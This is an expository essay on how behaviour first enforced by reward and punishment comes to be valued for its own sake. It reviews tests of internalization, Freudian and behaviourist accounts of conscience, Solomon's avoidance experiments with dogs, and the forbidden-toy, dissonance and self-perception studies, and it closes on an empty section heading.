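# How behaviour shaped by reward and punishment comes to be valued for its own sake

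## What counts as internalizing a norm, and how it is tested

Parents, teachers, armies and governments use reward and punishment to make people follow norms. Most people comply while somebody can praise or penalize them. Some continue when nobody can, without reward and even when complying leaves them worse off. Psychologists call this change internalization, meaning that a person comes to follow a norm for their own reasons rather than for an outside reward or sanction. They have argued about how it happens since the early twentieth century. Economists joined the debate later, focusing mostly on fines and payments, and since about 2022 AI researchers have asked whether anything comparable happens in models trained by reward.

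It is hard to establish that a child has internalized a norm, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a three-year-old grabs another child's toy truck, her father scolds her, and she puts it down. After this happens a few more times, she is alone with the truck one day and leaves it where it is. She may now care that it belongs to someone else. But she may also be acting from habit, expecting her father to find out, or wanting people to keep thinking of her as a good girl. She may have learned that taking things makes her feel guilty, and leave the truck alone to avoid that feeling. Or she may have lost interest in trucks, or be unusually good at resisting things she wants.

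Which of these explanations count as internalization depends partly on the definition used. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, include any self-regulated conduct that fits the rule and continues without surveillance, which would cover conduct driven by habit or guilt. *How we learn social norms* adds that the person keeps to the norm even when others do not, yet it also allows that a norm might be stored as a default, which is close to what learning theorists call a cached value. Self-determination theory, an account of motivation dating from 1985, treats internalization as a matter of degree, with guilt-avoidance as a shallow form and wholehearted acceptance as a deep one.

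### Norms, compliance and two senses of "for its own sake"

A norm is a shared rule about what one should or should not do, backed by approval, disapproval or sanction. There is no generally accepted definition, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Norms*, many definitions combine the same elements: a rule, sanctions from outside the person, and a group whose members recognize the rule and feel entitled to enforce it. The main dispute is over whether norms are conditional. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that most others follow it and think they ought to. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* contrasts this view with social domain theory, which separates conventions such as table manners from moral rules against harm but counts both as social norms. The broad usage is convenient here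 because the subject ranges from toy trucks to killing in war. Bicchieri's point matters for testing because a person who drops a rule as soon as others do probably followed it only because they did.

Compliance is doing what someone asks, whatever the motive. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* distinguishes willing from coerced compliance in children and acknowledges that the intention behind an act can be hard to judge. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman used the word more narrowly in a scheme from the 1950s, which he revisited in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). In that scheme, people "comply" to get a favourable reaction from someone, "identify" to keep up a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, and "internalize" when the new behaviour fits their own values.

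Intrinsic motivation means doing something because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate result, such as pay, praise, avoiding punishment or serving a value one holds. Someone who walks two miles to return a lost wallet, dislikes the walk, and would do it again is therefore extrinsically motivated but has still internalized a norm.

People say that both the keen chess player and the honest finder of lost property value what they do "for its own sake", but the chess player enjoys an activity, while the finder endorses a rule. Researchers use "intrinsic motivation" for both. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, apply the term to norms that have become goals in themselves, without suggesting that anyone enjoys following them. Self-determination theorists use it to mean enjoyment.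 To measure intrinsic motivation for wearing a face mask, Tögel and Kuhbandner (2026), in *Fear and the internalization of external regulation*, asked people whether wearing one brought them joy. They note that behaviour which began under outside pressure rarely becomes enjoyable. If payment spoils someone's pleasure in a puzzle, that is therefore not direct evidence that a fine will weaken anyone's honesty.

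### Five tests

**Behaviour without surveillance.** The most common way to test internalization is to see whether someone follows a rule when unsupervised. Kochanska and her coauthors tested about a hundred children in Iowa at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months of age. The mother forbade her child to touch a shelf of very attractive toys and enforced the ban throughout the laboratory visit. At the end she repeated the ban, gave the child a dull sorting task and went into the next room. After a minute an unfamiliar woman came in, played with three of the forbidden toys and left. The child then had six more minutes alone. Every five seconds, coders scored whether the child looked at the toys, touched them or played with them.

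A child who resists forbidden toys when no adult is about to intervene may still fear discovery, since her mother is behind the door and gave the order minutes ago. She may also have little interest in the toys, which Kochanska and colleagues allowed for by counting how often each child had turned towards them earlier. Self-control is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Inhibitory Control in Young Children and Its Role in Emerging Internalization* reports that children who were better at suppressing an impulse also did better when left alone with forbidden objects, chores and games that tempted them to cheat. Some of what these tests count as internalization is therefore the ability to keep a rule, whatever the child thinks of it.

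Five-year-olds steal less when another child is watching. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, gave children a sticker sheet with one sticker missing and left them beside a full set meant for another child. The children stole on 24% of trials when alone and on 4% when watched. The onlooker came from a different day-care group and had no authority to punish anyone, so concern for reputation is the most likely reason for the difference. Children also helped more when watched, 28% against 11%, but with 24 children in each group that difference was only a trend. Testing children alone therefore reduces the influence of reputation but may not eliminate it. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* cites an experiment in which children who had heard that they had a good reputation cheated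 less even with nobody in the room. In *Early Reputation Management*, photographs of eyes made young children more generous, whereas two earlier studies with stylized eyes had found no effect.

Failing the test is easier to interpret than passing it. A nine-year-old quoted in the interview study *Flirting with resistance* plays video games under the bedcovers after bedtime, which is compliance with very little internalization. Kelman showed the same difference between compliance and internalization in adults in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's school segregation decision, then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. Students who had heard a speaker with power over rewards and punishments reported a changed opinion only when that speaker would see their answers. Students who had heard a credible speaker instead reported the change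 in private too.

One test is whether people continue a behaviour when they know that the reward or threat itself has ended. Germany lifted its general mask mandate in April 2022. Eight to ten months later, Tögel and Kuhbandner asked 445 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine entering a supermarket where some shoppers wore masks and others did not. Ninety-three, or about 21%, said they would put one on.

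A fine cannot explain those 93 answers, but habit or worry about disapproving looks could, as the researchers acknowledge. The supermarket was also imaginary. The larger problem is that people who fear infection have a reason to wear a mask even without a mandate. Of those who strongly feared COVID-19, 75% said they would wear one, against 6.8% of those with no fear. Without a comparison group that never lived under the mandate, nobody can tell how many of the 93 had internalized anything from it. The test works best when following the rule brings the person no separate benefit.

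In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested whether people follow a rule when doing so costs them money. Online participants started with a dollar's worth of points and lost some every second until they had moved a circle across the screen. A red traffic light stood halfway across. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green, but also made clear that the fastest crossing paid the most. Participants were anonymous, breaking the rule hurt no one and carried no penalty, and waiting cost about half the money.

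About 70% of participants obeyed the rule by waiting. This fell to 58% when the researchers first had people answer two questions about what each choice would earn them, so part of the obedience was due to inattention. The cost of waiting and the anonymity together rule out gain, fear of punishment and concern for a victim as motives, and make reputation an unlikely one. Social expectations could still play a part. In a further experiment, participants said what they would do at different levels of compliance or disapproval among other people, and only about 23% would follow the rule at every level.

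Gächter and colleagues grant that their participants may have waited because an experimenter told them to, but answer that rules are demands by nature, so responding to a demand is what they are studying. This is a fair defence of a study of rule-following, but the waiting is weaker evidence of internalization, since someone who waits to please the experimenter is still working for approval. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, which used a similar task, acknowledges that it cannot separate people who want to please from people who dislike breaking rules. The sums were also small, around fifty cents. Nobody had trained the participants to wait at this particular light, so any norm they had internalized was a general respect for rules, acquired elsewhere.

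One test of whether a child has internalized a norm is whether it transfers to new settings. An accepted principle should carry over to a different toy in a different house, while a habit tied to one truck or an understanding with one parent should not. In a 1960 experiment, Kelman presented a new programme of science teaching either as something that admired groups supported or as a way of promoting personal responsibility. Listeners who heard the argument about responsibility applied their new attitude more readily to other issues.

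Small children transfer much less from one rule to another. Kochanska and colleagues looked for committed compliance, in which a young child follows a parent's request eagerly and without constant prompting. At 45 months, children showed it in 85% of the scored intervals when asked to leave toys alone, but in only 29% when asked to tidy up. Children who complied eagerly with one request were no more eager than others about the other request, apart from a single weak exception at 14 months. Children may take in rules one by one, or the two tasks may draw on different abilities, since fearful children were better at leaving the toys alone but no better at tidying up. A failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that a child hasn't internalized a norm. Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because a child can follow a rule in different houses out of fear of angry adults as well as out of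 principle.

For adults, moving to a new group can show whether they have internalized a norm. Social identity theory, as Kish Bar-On and Lamm describe it, holds that people follow norms to confirm their membership of a group and switch norms quickly when they join another. If someone still follows the old group's norm after the move, it is hard to explain this as a way of confirming membership.

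**Guilt or repair after a breach.** People who follow a rule only to escape punishment have no reason to be troubled by a breach that nobody will discover. Researchers therefore look for guilt or attempts at repair after a real or apparent transgression. *Parental socialization of guilt and shame in early childhood* describes a version of this test with Dutch children aged two to five, in which coders recorded signs of guilt and shame after a mishap, then any helpful acts. Habit alone would not lead us to expect such distress, but concern for reputation can also produce it if anyone else is in the room.

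The test cannot distinguish avoiding guilt from endorsing the norm, because it measures guilt. *The emergence of human prosociality* treats guilt and shame as punishments that children give themselves once they have taken in the group's norms. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, an analysis of a Chinese text of moral instruction for children, is less approving and describes such obedience as surveillance that has "moved inward". Repair is also ambiguous, because people may make amends to recover their own sense of worth. *Does helping now excuse cheating later?* calls this moral cleansing, but notes that some studies of such moral balancing in adults find no effect.

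Many studies replace these tests with questionnaires. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* uses mothers' ratings of how readily a child confesses, makes amends, and avoids forbidden behaviour when no adult is present, though mothers can't easily observe the last of these. Herbert, Kim and Kochanska (2025), in *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, had ten- and twelve-year-olds rate their own acceptance of adult values, but a child who wants to look good can claim to accept values without having internalized them.

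### Reading r and d

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together. Most of the correlations that Kochanska and colleagues found between a child's eager compliance with the mother and good conduct when alone were between about .2 and .4. Correlations of that size are large enough to detect in a group of a hundred children but far too weak to predict what one child will do. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At d = 0.4, the average member of the higher group outscores about 66% of the lower group, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

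## Conscience as conditioning or identification, 1900s to 1950s

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists had two general explanations for why a child keeps a rule when she is alone. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, held that children take their parents' authority into their own minds. The behaviourists, who modelled upbringing on laboratory experiments in learning, held that reward and punishment attach good and bad feelings to particular acts, and that those feelings remain after the parent leaves the room. Eleanor Maccoby, who had worked on one of the largest attempts to test these theories, traces the rise and decline of both in *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children* (1992).

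The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had already described the change that both theories set out to explain. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he wrote that upbringing imposes ways of thinking and acting that children would not have found for themselves, and that they stop feeling the pressure once it has given them habits that make it unnecessary. In his lectures on moral education, from 1902 and 1903, he argued that habit was not enough for morality and that people obey a moral rule because they respect its authority and are attached to the group whose rule it is. He therefore thought that school punishment worked mainly by expressing blame, which shows the class that the rule still holds, whereas pain alone teaches a child only to be careful. But Durkheim was writing about societies and classrooms, and he left it largely to psychologists to explain how an individual child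 comes to follow a rule without being scolded.

### Identification with the parent

In Freud's theory, conscience develops from a conflict between children's anger at their parents and their love for and dependence on them. The children get angry because parents have to stop them from doing much of what they want. In Maccoby's summary, children come to understand that this anger, and their sexual feelings towards a parent, could make them lose that parent's care. They resolve the conflict through identification. They model themselves on the parent and take over the parent's prohibitions, which form a conscience, or superego. Freud thought that children identify mainly with the parent of their own sex, who is their rival for the other parent and so more likely to retaliate. On this theory, the girl who leaves the toy truck alone is still obeying a parent's prohibition, which has become part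 of her own conscience.

Freud argued in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930) that the superego gets some of its force from the child's own anger, which turns back on her as guilt because she cannot safely attack her parents. This would explain why people feel guilty about things they have only wished to do, even though no parent could have found out about the wish, and why a child with lenient parents can grow up with a harsh conscience. Fear of punishment does not explain either well. Freud added that a strict upbringing also has an influence, which made this part of the theory very hard to test, because a severe conscience fits it whether the parents were strict or mild.

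### Approval and anxiety as learned feelings

The behaviourists explained good conduct by secondary reinforcement, in which something becomes rewarding because it has often accompanied something that already was. A baby sees its mother's face and hears her voice each time she feeds and comforts it, so her smile becomes rewarding in itself, and later so does praise.

That does not explain why a child behaves well when nobody is there to praise her. O. Hobart Mowrer, a learning theorist, based a possible explanation on talking birds. A bird that hears its trainer's words while it eats comes to find the sounds rewarding and starts to make them itself. A child might likewise tell herself "good girl" and feel some of what she felt when her mother said it. The Yale psychologists whose work Maccoby describes explained imitation similarly. Adults reward children so often for acting like adults that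 acting like an adult becomes rewarding.

The mechanism for restraint was conditioned anxiety. The girl reaches for the truck, her father shouts, and she takes fright. After a few repetitions, seeing the truck and feeling her arm reach out are enough to frighten her. If she draws back, the fear subsides, and the relief rewards her for drawing back. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, quotes Mowrer's argument that punishment is a form of avoidance learning in which the frightening signals come from the learner's own behaviour. The mechanism could therefore work without surveillance, because the girl still feels herself reaching when her father is away. James Dinsmoor, another learning theorist, argued that fear was unnecessary to the explanation. He thought it was enough that the sensations had become unpleasant and that any other movement ended them.

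The two theories differed most over how long the effect should last. Psychoanalysts regarded what a child acquires in the first few years as nearly irreversible. Behaviourists expected habits to fade once the rewards and punishments stopped, and according to Maccoby they considered early habits no harder to unlearn than later ones. If the behaviourists were right, a norm that persists after enforcement ends needs a special explanation.

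Gordon Allport, who studied personality at Harvard, thought that adults very often come to value for its own sake something they first did as a means to an end, and continue it after the original motive has gone. In 1937 he named this functional autonomy. One of his examples was a former sailor who longs for the sea, which he first knew only as a way to earn a living. Another was a craftsman who feels bound to do a careful job although his income no longer depends on it. Only the craftsman's case resembles an internalized norm, because he is keeping to a standard, whereas the sailor has come to enjoy an activity.

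Critics objected that Allport had named the phenomenon without explaining it. The objection is fair, because he gave no good way to predict which means would become ends. Most do not. For example, few people who took the bus to work for thirty years keep riding it after they retire. A behaviourist could also reply that the craftsman still gets rewards, such as praise from customers or from himself. Settling the dispute required controlling all the rewards and punishments and then removing them.

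### Dogs that went on avoiding

In 1953 Richard Solomon and two colleagues put dogs, one at a time, in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. A signal came on, and ten seconds later a strong electric shock ran through the floor until the dog jumped to the other side. The dogs soon learned to jump before the shock came. The experimenters then stopped the shocks, but the dogs went on jumping at the signal for about 200 trials, if anything faster than before. When the experimenters tried to break the habit by shocking the dogs for jumping, many jumped anyway.

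Solomon explained this with a two-process theory, which Feuerbacher and Wynne summarize in *A History of Dogs as Subjects in North American Experimental Psychological Research*. The dog learns to fear the signal because the shock follows it, and learns to jump because jumping relieves the fear. A dog that jumps at once never stays long enough to discover that the shock has gone, and it gets away before much fear has built up, so the fear has little chance to fade. In 1958 Solomon's student Abraham Black tested this idea by paralysing trained dogs with the drug curare and repeatedly giving them the signal without the shock. Once they could move again, these dogs gave up the avoidance response in far fewer trials than dogs that had been free to keep making it.

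Someone who always obeys may, like the dogs, never find out that the penalty has gone. Obeying long after enforcement stops is therefore weak evidence of conviction unless the person knows that it has stopped. The Germans who were asked about masks after the mandate knew that it had ended.

The persistence was also less general than the jumping dogs suggest. William James, a researcher who compared breeds in the 1940s, found that excitable dogs such as German shepherds and terriers were slow to give up a response to a painful stimulus. One had lifted its paw at the signal 600 times since the shocks stopped and was still doing so. Persistence also depended on the kind of response, and those the animals learned slowly faded quickly. Solomon points out that dogs in the two-compartment box needed 5 to 15 training trials, whereas dogs that had to lift a paw, which is close to a reflex, needed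 roughly 200 to 600.

The dogs had learned to perform an action, jumping, but parents mostly use punishment to stop a child from doing something, and many psychologists doubted that punishment had lasting effects of this kind. B. F. Skinner had reported in 1938 that a slap on the paw made rats press a lever less for a while, but did not change the total number of presses they made before giving up. He concluded that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily, and he banned it from the utopia in his novel *Walden Two*. Solomon called this view a legend. He noted that in experiments with rats, cats and dogs, the effects of shocks from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes ranged from no suppression to complete suppression with no visible recovery. Even a very mild punishment could have long-lasting effects if the animal had another way to get what it wanted. When John Whiting and Mowrer punished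 rats for taking one route to food and then opened another, the rats never went back to the old one.

Solomon thought the same principle could produce "a highly reliable dog or child". In preliminary work, his laboratory swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. Puppies then given only horsemeat would starve to death rather than eat it, though they ate pellets eagerly whenever they were available. He presented this as research on conscience. *February 28, 1962* (1962), an entry in Vassar College's chronology, records that he lectured there on "Conscience and Resistance to Temptation in Dogs and Children".

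A fuller experiment, which Solomon published with two colleagues in 1968, varied the timing of the swat. The researchers swatted some puppies as they touched the meat and others five or fifteen seconds after they began eating. All the puppies learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter was in the room. The researchers then left each hungry puppy alone with a large dish of meat and a few pellets. Puppies that had been swatted immediately went many days without eating the meat, while those swatted after fifteen seconds ate it much sooner. The puppies punished late, however, seemed more fearful after eating.

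A conditioned-anxiety account would predict this result. A dog swatted early becomes afraid as it approaches, while one swatted late becomes afraid afterwards. The dogs with the least restraint also cringed the most, which an owner coming home would probably call guilt. Researchers who use guilt and good conduct as two measures of one conscience should not assume that they go together.

### The timing of a reprimand

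Justin Aronfreed, who like Solomon worked at the University of Pennsylvania, studied the timing of punishment in children. In an experiment he published with Arthur Reber in 1965, boys repeatedly chose between an attractive toy and a dull one. The experimenter told some boys off as they reached for the attractive toy and others after they had picked it up. He then left each boy by himself with another pair of toys. The boys who had been told off while reaching were more likely to leave the attractive toy alone.

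The puppies and the boys behaved alike, but the boys could understand what the adult said, which allows another explanation. A boy who hears "no" while reaching learns that he must not take the toy, whereas one who hears it later may wonder whether he held it wrongly or for too long. In further experiments, Aronfreed found that a late reprimand worked better when it came with a reason, which is hard to explain by the timing of fear alone.

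Aronfreed also tried to explain self-criticism without identification. He taught children a neutral word as a label for a mistake and varied when they heard it. Children more often applied the word to their own later mistakes if they had heard it as a punishment was ending. Aronfreed reasoned that the word had become a signal of relief, so saying it eased their anxiety. The experiment shows that a child can pick up a critic's words from a stranger in a single session, whereas a psychoanalyst would see the child as taking over a parent's voice.

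None of this shows that the boys accepted the rule. If internalization only means keeping a rule without surveillance, the puppies and many of the boys had internalized it. Herbert Kelman made a finer distinction in his work with adults. His 1958 experiment on school segregation included, besides the powerful speaker and the credible one, a speaker whom the students would find attractive as a member of their own group. Students who heard that recording reported the new opinion in private, as the credible speaker's listeners did, but only while the speaker was fresh in their minds. Some weeks later, in a different setting, the change had largely disappeared.

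In *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961), Kelman generalized from an experiment in which students listened to a short recording. He proposed that people who comply express an opinion only when they are being watched, people who identify express it when the relationship is on their minds, and people who internalize express it whenever they see that an issue bears on their values. Freud had used identification to explain how a parent's values become the child's own, whereas Kelman used the term for a sincere belief that still depends on the relationship with the other person. Such a brief experiment with students cannot show which description fits a child who has lived with her parents for years.

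### The Sears studies

The large studies of real families tried to combine the two theories. From the 1930s, psychologists at Yale had been restating Freud's ideas in the language of learning. Robert Sears, who led the work on child-rearing, explained identification as the child's way of supplying a missing reward. A mother's care makes her presence rewarding, so when she is away, or withholds affection after misbehaviour, the child copies what she does and says. Children should therefore develop the strongest conscience when their mothers are warm and punish by withdrawing love.

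Sears, Maccoby and Harry Levin interviewed nearly 400 mothers and published the results in 1957 as *Patterns of Child Rearing*. The mothers' accounts gave the theory some support, since warm mothers who withdrew love tended to report children with a stronger conscience. But each mother was describing both her methods and her child, and a mother who thought well of her methods may also have thought well of her child. The researchers also had separate assessments of the children's personalities, but found so few links between these and the mothers' accounts that, as Maccoby recalls, they published almost nothing relating the two.

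Sears tried again with two other colleagues in *Identification and Child Rearing* (1965). They observed about forty preschool children, including with their parents, and gave them a wider range of tests. In one, an adult asked the child to guard a hamster in an open box, then left the room, which contained distracting toys. When the child looked away, the hamster dropped through a false floor, and the researchers recorded how the child reacted. The results again failed to support identification as the main route to a well-socialized child. If adult-like behaviour, resistance to temptation and guilt all came from identification, they should have appeared together in the same children. Maccoby reports that they did not, and that they did not have similar causes in upbringing.

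The two studies had different weaknesses. With only forty children, the 1965 study would often have missed a modest effect, because a correlation in a sample that small has to be above about .3 before researchers can distinguish it from chance. The 1957 study's sample of nearly 400 could reveal correlations as small as .1, so its likelier problem was measurement, since mothers may not remember or admit what they do, and a short test captures only a little of a child's personality. Freud's theory also concerned unconscious conflict, which neither interviews nor tests with hamsters measure directly. Maccoby herself concludes that the weak results disproved neither theory, and suspects that the two were less compatible than the people combining them had admitted.

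In her view, both theories lost ground because of findings from elsewhere in psychology. Noam Chomsky and early students of child language showed that reinforcement by parents had little to do with how children learn to speak. Research on attachment, the bond between infant and caregiver, found that babies whose mothers respond to their crying come to cry less, although a simple reinforcement theory predicts more. Albert Bandura showed that children learn new behaviour just by watching someone, with no reward. They even copied unfamiliar people on film, so they did not need the intense relationship with a parent that Freud's theory required. Later studies also found that boys and girls did not particularly resemble their same-sex parent in masculinity or femininity. Martin Hoffman's research on school-age children went against Freud and Sears more directly. Parents' explanations of how a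 child's acts affect other people predicted an internalized morality, but their withdrawal of love did not.

Both theories also assumed that parents are the main source of a child's morality. Grusec and Davidov, in *Socializing Children*, point out that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had given parents a smaller part in moral development as early as 1932. They think no single mechanism accounts for socialization, because a child has different kinds of relationship with the people who bring her up, and each kind works by its own rules. If so, both theories were wrong to explain everything from table manners to guilt by one process.

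In the late 1930s, Kurt Lewin and his colleagues compared groups of schoolchildren working under different styles of adult leadership. Compared with children under an autocratic leader, those under a democratic one became more involved in their projects, were less hostile to one another, and worked better when the leader was out of the room.

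## Mild threats and small rewards, from 1957

Leon Festinger, a former student of Lewin's, published a theory in 1957 which implied that light pressure can change people's minds more than heavy pressure does. The theory concerned cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs conflict, or when a belief conflicts with something they have done. Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared it to hunger because both drive people to act, but said hunger is usually easier to relieve. People cannot undo what they have done, so they often change their opinion instead.

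A reward or a threat matters in this theory because it gives people a reason for what they did. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) expressed the amount of dissonance as a function of D / (D + C). If a man says in public the opposite of what he thinks, D is the weight of everything that conflicts with his statement, above all his real opinion, and C is the weight of everything that fits it, such as a payment. If D is 4 and C is 1, the fraction is 0.8. If a larger payment raises C to 12, the fraction falls to 0.25. The man should therefore change his opinion most when the pressure was only just enough to make him speak, because with any less he would have kept quiet and had nothing to justify. Festinger could not measure D or C, so the formula predicts only the direction of the effect.

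In 1953, Herbert Kelman offered people rewards for stating an opinion they did not hold. The larger reward changed their opinions less than the smaller one, but it also induced more of them to make the statement, so the two groups were not comparable. Kelman had expected the larger reward to change opinions more. Learning theorists would have predicted the same, since a bigger reward should do more to strengthen whatever earns it.

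Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then claimed that an assistant had not turned up, and offered some students $1 and others $20, more than $200 in today's money, to tell the next participant, a woman, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards an interviewer who did not know what each student had been paid asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The $1 group averaged +1.35 and the $20 group −0.05, while students who had not told anyone the tasks were fun averaged −0.45. Each average came from only 20 students. The researchers dropped 11 others, including some who refused the money or told the woman the truth. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, and people who resist a request may be the least likely to change their minds, so excluding them could have exaggerated the difference.

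### The forbidden toy

The next well-known experiment was closer to ordinary upbringing, because an adult forbade children to play with a toy. Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, reasoned that a child who gives up an attractive toy under a severe threat knows exactly why she did so. A mild threat gives her less reason to give it up, so she could resolve the conflict between wanting the toy and avoiding it by deciding that it was not very good.

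They tested 22 children aged about four at the Harvard preschool, where the experimenter had spent several weeks playing with the children so that they knew him. He showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank, a fire engine and a set of dishes, and ranked them by asking which toy in each of the ten possible pairs the child would rather play with. He put the child's second favourite on a table, said he had to go out for a few minutes, and told the child to play with anything except that toy. In the mild condition he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe condition he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was "just a baby".

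The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes. One or two children touched the toy, but none played with it. He then came back, let the child play with everything, and repeated the ranking. Every child went through both conditions, about 45 days apart. Half the children started with the mild threat and half with the severe one.

| When the child ranked the toy again | Higher than before | Same | Lower than before |
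|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Just after a severe threat (22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Just after the man took the toy away, with no threat (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| About 45 days after a mild threat (11 children) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| About 45 days after a severe threat (11 children) | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Eight children liked the toy less after the mild threat, and none did after the severe one. A difference this large would arise by chance fewer than three times in a thousand. But much of the difference came from children who liked the toy more after the severe threat, so the researchers needed to know whether the threat had caused that. Several weeks later they repeated the procedure with half of the children, but instead of making a threat, the man carried the toy out of the room with him. Seven of the 11 ranked it higher, the same proportion as after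 the severe threat. The toy apparently became more appealing either because the man had drawn attention to it or because the children had tired of the other four. The severe threat had no visible effect beyond this increase, whereas the mild threat counteracted it.

Even so, 14 of the 22 children did not lower their opinion of the toy after the mild threat. The two threats differed in more than severity, since only the severe one included an insult and the loss of a playmate. The man who made the threats also collected the second ranking, so he knew what answer the theory predicted.

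The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. At the start of their second session, some 45 days after the first threat, five of the 11 children who had received the mild threat still ranked the toy lower, compared with two of the 11 who had received the severe one. Chance could easily produce that difference. Aronson and Carlsmith did not expect much more from a single mild threat, which they called "a tiny fraction of a child's life", and thought that a lasting change would take consistently mild threats over a long period.

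Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, measured what children did later rather than how they ranked toys. He told children not to play with a very desirable toy, under a high or a low threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, those who had resisted got another chance to play with it, with the threat removed. The children who had resisted under the low threat were less likely to play with it. Textbooks agree on this result but give different percentages. In Freedman's comparison groups, the adult had stayed in the room the first time, so the children had little temptation to resist, and the severity of the threat made no difference to what they did later. This suggests that the effect depended on having held back while alone, and it makes it less likely that severe threats simply make a toy more memorable.

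Freedman's children avoided the toy after the threat was gone, but perhaps only because they had lost interest in it. A girl who has decided that a truck is boring may still think it is fine to take other people's trucks. Aronson and Carlsmith hoped that the same process would form values, so that mildly threatening a child for hitting would lower her opinion of hitting. They cited the finding of Sears and others that children whose parents punish aggression severely tend to be more aggressive, but this is weak evidence because aggressive children may provoke more severe punishment.

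In 1958, Judson Mills asked sixth-grade children how wrong cheating was, gave them a contest in which they could cheat, and then asked again. Those who had cheated became more lenient about cheating, and those who had resisted became stricter. This fits dissonance theory, but the children chose whether to cheat, so other differences between the two groups may explain the result. Mark Lepper, a psychologist at Stanford, avoided this problem in an experiment published in 1973. His second-graders resisted an attractive toy under a mild or a severe threat. Some weeks later, a different adult gave them a game in which they could win a prize by lying about their score. The children who had received the mild threat cheated less than those who had received the severe one. Boredom with the toy cannot explain this difference. Lepper thought that the children in the mild condition had concluded that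 they were good at keeping rules.

### Self-perception

Lepper's explanation came from Daryl Bem, who had argued in 1967 that dissonance theorists did not need to assume any inner discomfort. In Bem's theory of self-perception, people who are unsure what they think work it out as an observer would, from what they did and the pressures on them at the time. A student paid $20 to praise a dull task can attribute his praise to the money, but a student paid $1 cannot, so he infers that he must have quite liked the task. The textbook chapter *changing attitudes by changing behavior* applies the same reasoning to the forbidden toy. A child who is unsure how much she likes the toy sees herself leaving it alone for no strong reason, and concludes that she does not like it much. Bem described the Stanford experiment to other people and asked them to guess how the participant felt about the tasks. Their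 guesses followed the same pattern as the real ratings, although they had not taken part and so had no discomfort to relieve.

The two theories make different predictions about discomfort. If discomfort drives the change of opinion, people should change less when they can blame the feeling on something else. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a placebo before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Those who believed the pill would make them tense did not change their opinion, which supports Festinger. Later experimenters repeated the result with other unpleasant things to blame, such as the lighting in the room. According to *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State*, however, people could also blame the feeling on cartoons or pleasant pictures, which is hard to explain if dissonance is unpleasant. Some theorists concluded that dissonance begins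 as neutral arousal, which people then interpret as good or bad.

The theories also differ over strong opinions. Dissonance should be greatest when people act against something they firmly believe, but according to self-perception theory those people have no need to infer their opinion from their behaviour. In 1977 Fazio, Zanna and Cooper compared students who argued for a position they rejected with students who argued for one slightly more extreme than their own. Both groups changed their views when they had chosen to write, but being able to blame their discomfort on something else prevented the change only in the first group. The researchers concluded that each theory was right about a different kind of case, but they had very little data. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists the sizes of 104 experiments of this type, and the two from 1977 averaged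 ten and eight people per condition.

Under Festinger's theory, a child has to feel some conflict before her attitude changes, but if Bem is right, a parent could change it without that conflict by telling her what to conclude about herself.

### Telling children what they are like

In 1975 Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen tested this approach on littering in three fifth-grade classes. For several days, teachers and other school staff told one class that its members were tidy and cared about litter. They told another class why it should be tidy, and said nothing special to the third. The researchers then handed out wrapped items and counted how many wrappers ended up in the bin. The class told it was tidy improved most and was still tidy two weeks later. The class told it should be tidy improved less and soon slipped back.

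The researchers gave every child in a class the same treatment, so in effect they compared three classes rather than several dozen independent children. One popular child who disliked mess could have influenced a whole class. The label was also a form of praise, which is a reward, and it gave the children a reputation to keep up. Either the praise or the reputation could explain the result without self-perception.

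In 1980 Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tried to separate the effect of calling a child helpful from the effect of praising what the child did. They encouraged children to give some of their winnings from a game to poor children. They told some of the children that they had shared because they were the kind of person who likes to help, and told others that sharing had been a nice thing to do. Later the children had chances to help in other ways, for example by making things for children in hospital. At about eight years old, children who were told they were helpful people helped more in these new situations than those who were told that sharing was nice. At about ten, the two remarks worked equally well, and at five or six neither carried over to new situations.

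Grusec and Redler suggested that younger children do not yet see themselves as having lasting traits, while ten-year-olds can draw conclusions about their character from simple praise. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with a self-perception account of the forbidden-toy experiment, in which the children were only four. Perhaps they could infer that they disliked a toy but not that they were obedient. If so, mild threats might change preschoolers' desires well before their beliefs about what is right.

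### Just enough pressure

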